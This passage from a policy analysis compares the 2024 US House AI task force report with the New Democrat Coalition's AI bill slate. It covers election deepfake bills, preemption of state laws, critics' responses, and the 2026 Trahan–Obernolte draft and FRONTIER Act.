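The working group's first public cause was elections, which Kilmer raised in a letter to the AI and social media companies. Two of the ten bills in the slate were also about elections. In a statement on the slate published by the New Democrat Coalition, Kilmer listed "risks to our democracy" among the problems the bills would address.

The report has no elections chapter. It covers deepfakes mainly in its chapter on content authenticity, which deals with how to show where a piece of media came from and whether anyone has altered it. That chapter advises Congress to address "demonstrable harms, not speculative harms".

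The report still mentioned elections. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) collected fifteen responses from outside experts and organizations. In one, Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) welcomed the report's call to better understand when AI poses risks to elections, among other things. Maya Wiley, who leads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and had spoken to the task force, went further and asked for specific measures against AI disinformation that undermines the right to vote, including ways to identify deepfakes.

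Kilmer's bill would amend the main federal campaign finance law to ban materially deceptive AI-generated audio, images and video about federal candidates in political ads, some issue ads and fundraising.

The main objection to a ban like this is that it restricts political speech, which American courts protect more strongly than almost any other kind. A government that bans political speech because of its content usually must prove that it has a compelling reason and that no milder rule would work. Opponents say milder remedies exist, since a candidate can deny that a recording is real and journalists can show that it is fake. They also worry that a campaign could call an unflattering parody "deceptive" and ask a judge to order it taken down days before a vote.

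These arguments had succeeded in court two and a half months before the task force published its report. On 2 October 2024, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge blocked most of a new California law against deceptive election deepfakes, after the creator of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued.

House Republicans had a further reason to be suspicious, because they had spent much of 2023 and 2024 investigating whether federal officials had pushed social media companies to remove conservative posts. A federal definition of deceptive content could look like another such effort. Two Republican senators, Josh Hawley and Susan Collins, nonetheless led the Senate version with the Democrats Amy Klobuchar and Chris Coons. The Senate Rules Committee approved it 9–2 in May 2024, according to *Senate committee passes three bills to safeguard elections from AI*, from Klobuchar's office. But even two firm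 opponents on the task force would have been enough to keep the idea out of its report.

Supporters of the ban reply that it is narrow. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that backed the Senate bill, described it as a ban on intentionally distributing certain categories of content, and the Senate text exempted satire and parody. Another supporter, Issue One, cited an AI fake of President Biden that someone used before New Hampshire's 2024 primary to try to mislead voters about when and how to vote. Klobuchar argued that the country needed a federal rule because "we cannot rely on a patchwork of state laws and voluntary commitments," the law firm Mintz (2024) reported. By her count, 14 states had already passed some form of labeling requirement.

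The New Hampshire fake was a demonstrable harm. But by December the election was over, and there had been fewer such cases than many people had feared. Meta said that month that AI content about elections, politics and social topics had made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around that year's major elections. So the case for a ban was probably harder to make when the task force finished its report than when Kilmer introduced his bill.

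None of this explains why the report also omits Chrissy Houlahan's bill on election offices, which would not restrict anyone's speech. The bill would have the Election Assistance Commission, a small federal agency that helps states run elections, work with NIST on voluntary guidelines about using AI to run elections, cybersecurity, and how offices should respond when AI spreads false information. The Senate committee approved its version 11–0 after adding a requirement for a study of how AI affected the 2024 elections. That study could have given Congress the evidence of real harm that the task force wanted.

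The task force had expertise on elections, since one of its Republicans, Laurel Lee, had been Florida's chief election official. Perhaps the members cared less about elections six weeks after one, and a modest bill had no obvious place in a report without an elections chapter.

Neither bill became law. Kilmer introduced his on 14 May 2024, the day before the Senate committee met and about a week before the working group endorsed it. The *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2024) shows no action after its introduction. The bill expired in January 2025, when Kilmer, who had not run for reelection, left Congress.

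### Robocalls, accountability and internet freedom

The report does not recommend the disclosure rule in Eric Sorensen's QUIET Act, though it discusses the problem behind the bill. Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, told Iyer and Hendrix that the report drew attention to the use of deepfakes and voice cloning for fraud.

One reason may be that the Federal Communications Commission had already ruled, in February 2024, that existing limits on artificial voices in robocalls covered AI-generated voices. The report's first principle is to check whether existing law already deals with a problem, and existing law partly covered this one. Sorensen's bill would have gone further than the ruling by covering texts and raising the penalties for impersonation.

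Something similar happened to Josh Harder's AI Accountability Act. The bill would have the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications, study how companies could assure people that an AI system is trustworthy. The agency would also hold public meetings and recommend what information people affected by AI should be able to get. But in March 2024, two months before the slate came out, NTIA published a long report on AI accountability without an order from Congress.

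The House report supports the same general aim. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, praised it for proposing more investment in standards, evaluations and research. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favors light regulation, liked its emphasis on industry-led testing. Praise from both suggests that the recommendations were broad. Harder's bill was more specific about who should do the work and whom they should consult.

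The absence of the Global Internet Freedom Act is the easiest to explain. The bill concerns what the State Department writes about internet freedom in other countries, so even a task force that supported it would have had little reason to include it in a report on domestic AI policy.

### What the report covered and the slate did not

The report also has chapters on agriculture, energy, copyright and other intellectual property, open models, and the preemption of state laws. No bill on the slate dealt mainly with any of these subjects. Ten bills may simply have been too few to cover everything, and members of the working group had taken up some of the missing subjects elsewhere.

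On energy, for example, Beyer had joined Eshoo in introducing the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act in February 2024, which would have NIST develop ways to measure AI's effects on the environment. The report also recommends better standards for measuring AI's energy use. The coalition already had a separate slate of farm bills, so it had little need to put farming on its AI list.

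The report differed from Beyer, at least, on copyright. His AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would require developers to disclose information about their training data, which could help writers and artists find out whether a company had used their work. The task force preferred to let the courts settle many of the disputes first. Iyer and Hendrix reported that Courtney Radsch of the Center for Journalism and Liberty complained that this meant waiting years for lawsuits to finish. Beyer's bill was not on the slate, so it may not reflect the working group's position.

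Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can run or modify the model. The task force saw these models as a source of innovation and found too little evidence to justify restricting them, though it wanted the government to keep monitoring the risks. The slate does not show where the working group stood on open models.

The slate does not include sectoral regulation as a principle, but its bills fit that approach well because they give tasks to existing agencies, such as the Labor Department, NTIA and the Election Assistance Commission. The working group could have written the same list without believing in sectoral regulation or even discussing it.

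Preemption is the most important of these subjects because it determines who gets to regulate AI. Congress can override state laws completely, or it can set a minimum standard and let the states go further. The task force described these options and recommended a study of the federal and state rules that already applied, but it did not recommend overriding any of them.

Readers drew different conclusions from this chapter. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation of technology, said it highlighted the benefits of replacing state laws with one national framework. Venzke of the ACLU concluded that Congress should avoid cutting off the states' authority unnecessarily. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought the task force "completely punts" on the issue. Thierer's reading is the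 most accurate, since a study doesn't commit Congress to anything. The report and the slate therefore differ less on preemption than a whole chapter on it suggests.

### What did critics want instead?

Many of the groups that Iyer and Hendrix quoted liked the report's account of the risks but wanted firmer action. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, said the report described many harms but offered "few meaningful policy recommendations." Wiley wanted regular testing of AI systems and a ban on biased ones. Willmary Escoto of Access Now, a digital rights group, suggested requiring companies to assess a system's likely effects before using it. The ACLU and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law urged Congress to pass the AI Civil Rights Act, a bill against discrimination by algorithms.

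Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, objected to the whole approach. Its head of technology policy, Amina Fazlullah, argued that regulating sector by sector, after harm has occurred, would let serious, preventable harms continue. She compared this approach to Congress's treatment of social media. She also said the report had missed a chance to use the Digital Equity Act to teach AI literacy, as Blunt Rochester's bill would have done.

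The task force argued that AI is changing too fast for Congress to settle the matter with one law. If lawmakers act in small steps, they can learn from each one and avoid writing rules for risks that never appear. Chilson made much the same argument in support of the report, saying that AI is general-purpose and fast-evolving. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on Congress taking those steps, and the task force had not publicly agreed on even one bill.

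Most of these criticisms would also apply to the New Dems' slate, which was no stricter on testing or bias. The exception is elections, where the working group had offered the kind of concrete measure that Wiley found missing from the report.

### Did the task force influence the New Dems?

In summer 2025 the coalition published an Innovation Agenda, which takes a much clearer position on regulation than the slate did. It rejects licensing, which would require developers to get the government's permission to build or release certain models. It favors incremental rules and calls for uniform federal standards.

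This position resembles the task force's. Incremental regulation was one of the report's principles, and seven New Dems had taken part in the work. The case that the task force influenced the coalition is therefore at least as strong as the case for the reverse. But it has the same weakness, because the New Dems could have reached this position on their own. Their slate was already a list of small, separate bills, and a pro-business caucus was unlikely to demand licenses.

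The request for uniform standards was a bigger change, since the slate had offered no general policy on state AI laws. But the report is not an obvious source for the request, because the task force had only recommended a study. Events outside both groups probably mattered more. Colorado had passed a broad AI law in May 2024, and Thierer warned that other states would follow. Then, in May 2025, House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. No House Democrat voted for the bill, and the Senate removed the ban on enforcement in July by 99 votes to 1.

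Asking for federal standards let the New Dems support national rules without supporting a plan that would have blocked state laws and put nothing in their place. "Uniform" suggests more than a minimum that states could exceed, but the agenda's request was too general to establish which state laws would be overridden.

### The Trahan and Obernolte draft

Lori Trahan of Massachusetts was a founding member of the working group but did not serve on the task force. On 4 June 2026, she and Obernolte released their draft of the Great American AI Act. The bill would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

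The draft was 269 pages long. Its sponsors wanted comments from companies, researchers and the public before formally introducing it, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported that the draft would put existing federal AI programs into law. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

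The draft's preemption provisions go well beyond the task force's report, and the duties it places on the largest developers are closer to the openness that Beyer had wanted from them. Obernolte had also changed his approach. He had argued for many small bills, but was now circulating something that looked rather like one huge act.

Trahan did not speak for her party. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times, though its headline does not specify how many. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group objected on different grounds, saying the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

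Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the larger draft. Its five original cosponsors included Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who had served on the task force.

The bill's requirements depend on the developer's size. They include independent audits, reports of serious safety incidents, and model cards, which are documents that describe what a model can do and how its developer tested it. In their summary, the sponsors also promise uniform national standards that would avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would therefore probably limit what states can do, as the June draft would have.

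The latest available coverage of the FRONTIER Act is from the end of July 2026, when Obernolte had just introduced it. Like the other pending bills, it will expire when the current Congress ends unless it becomes law first.
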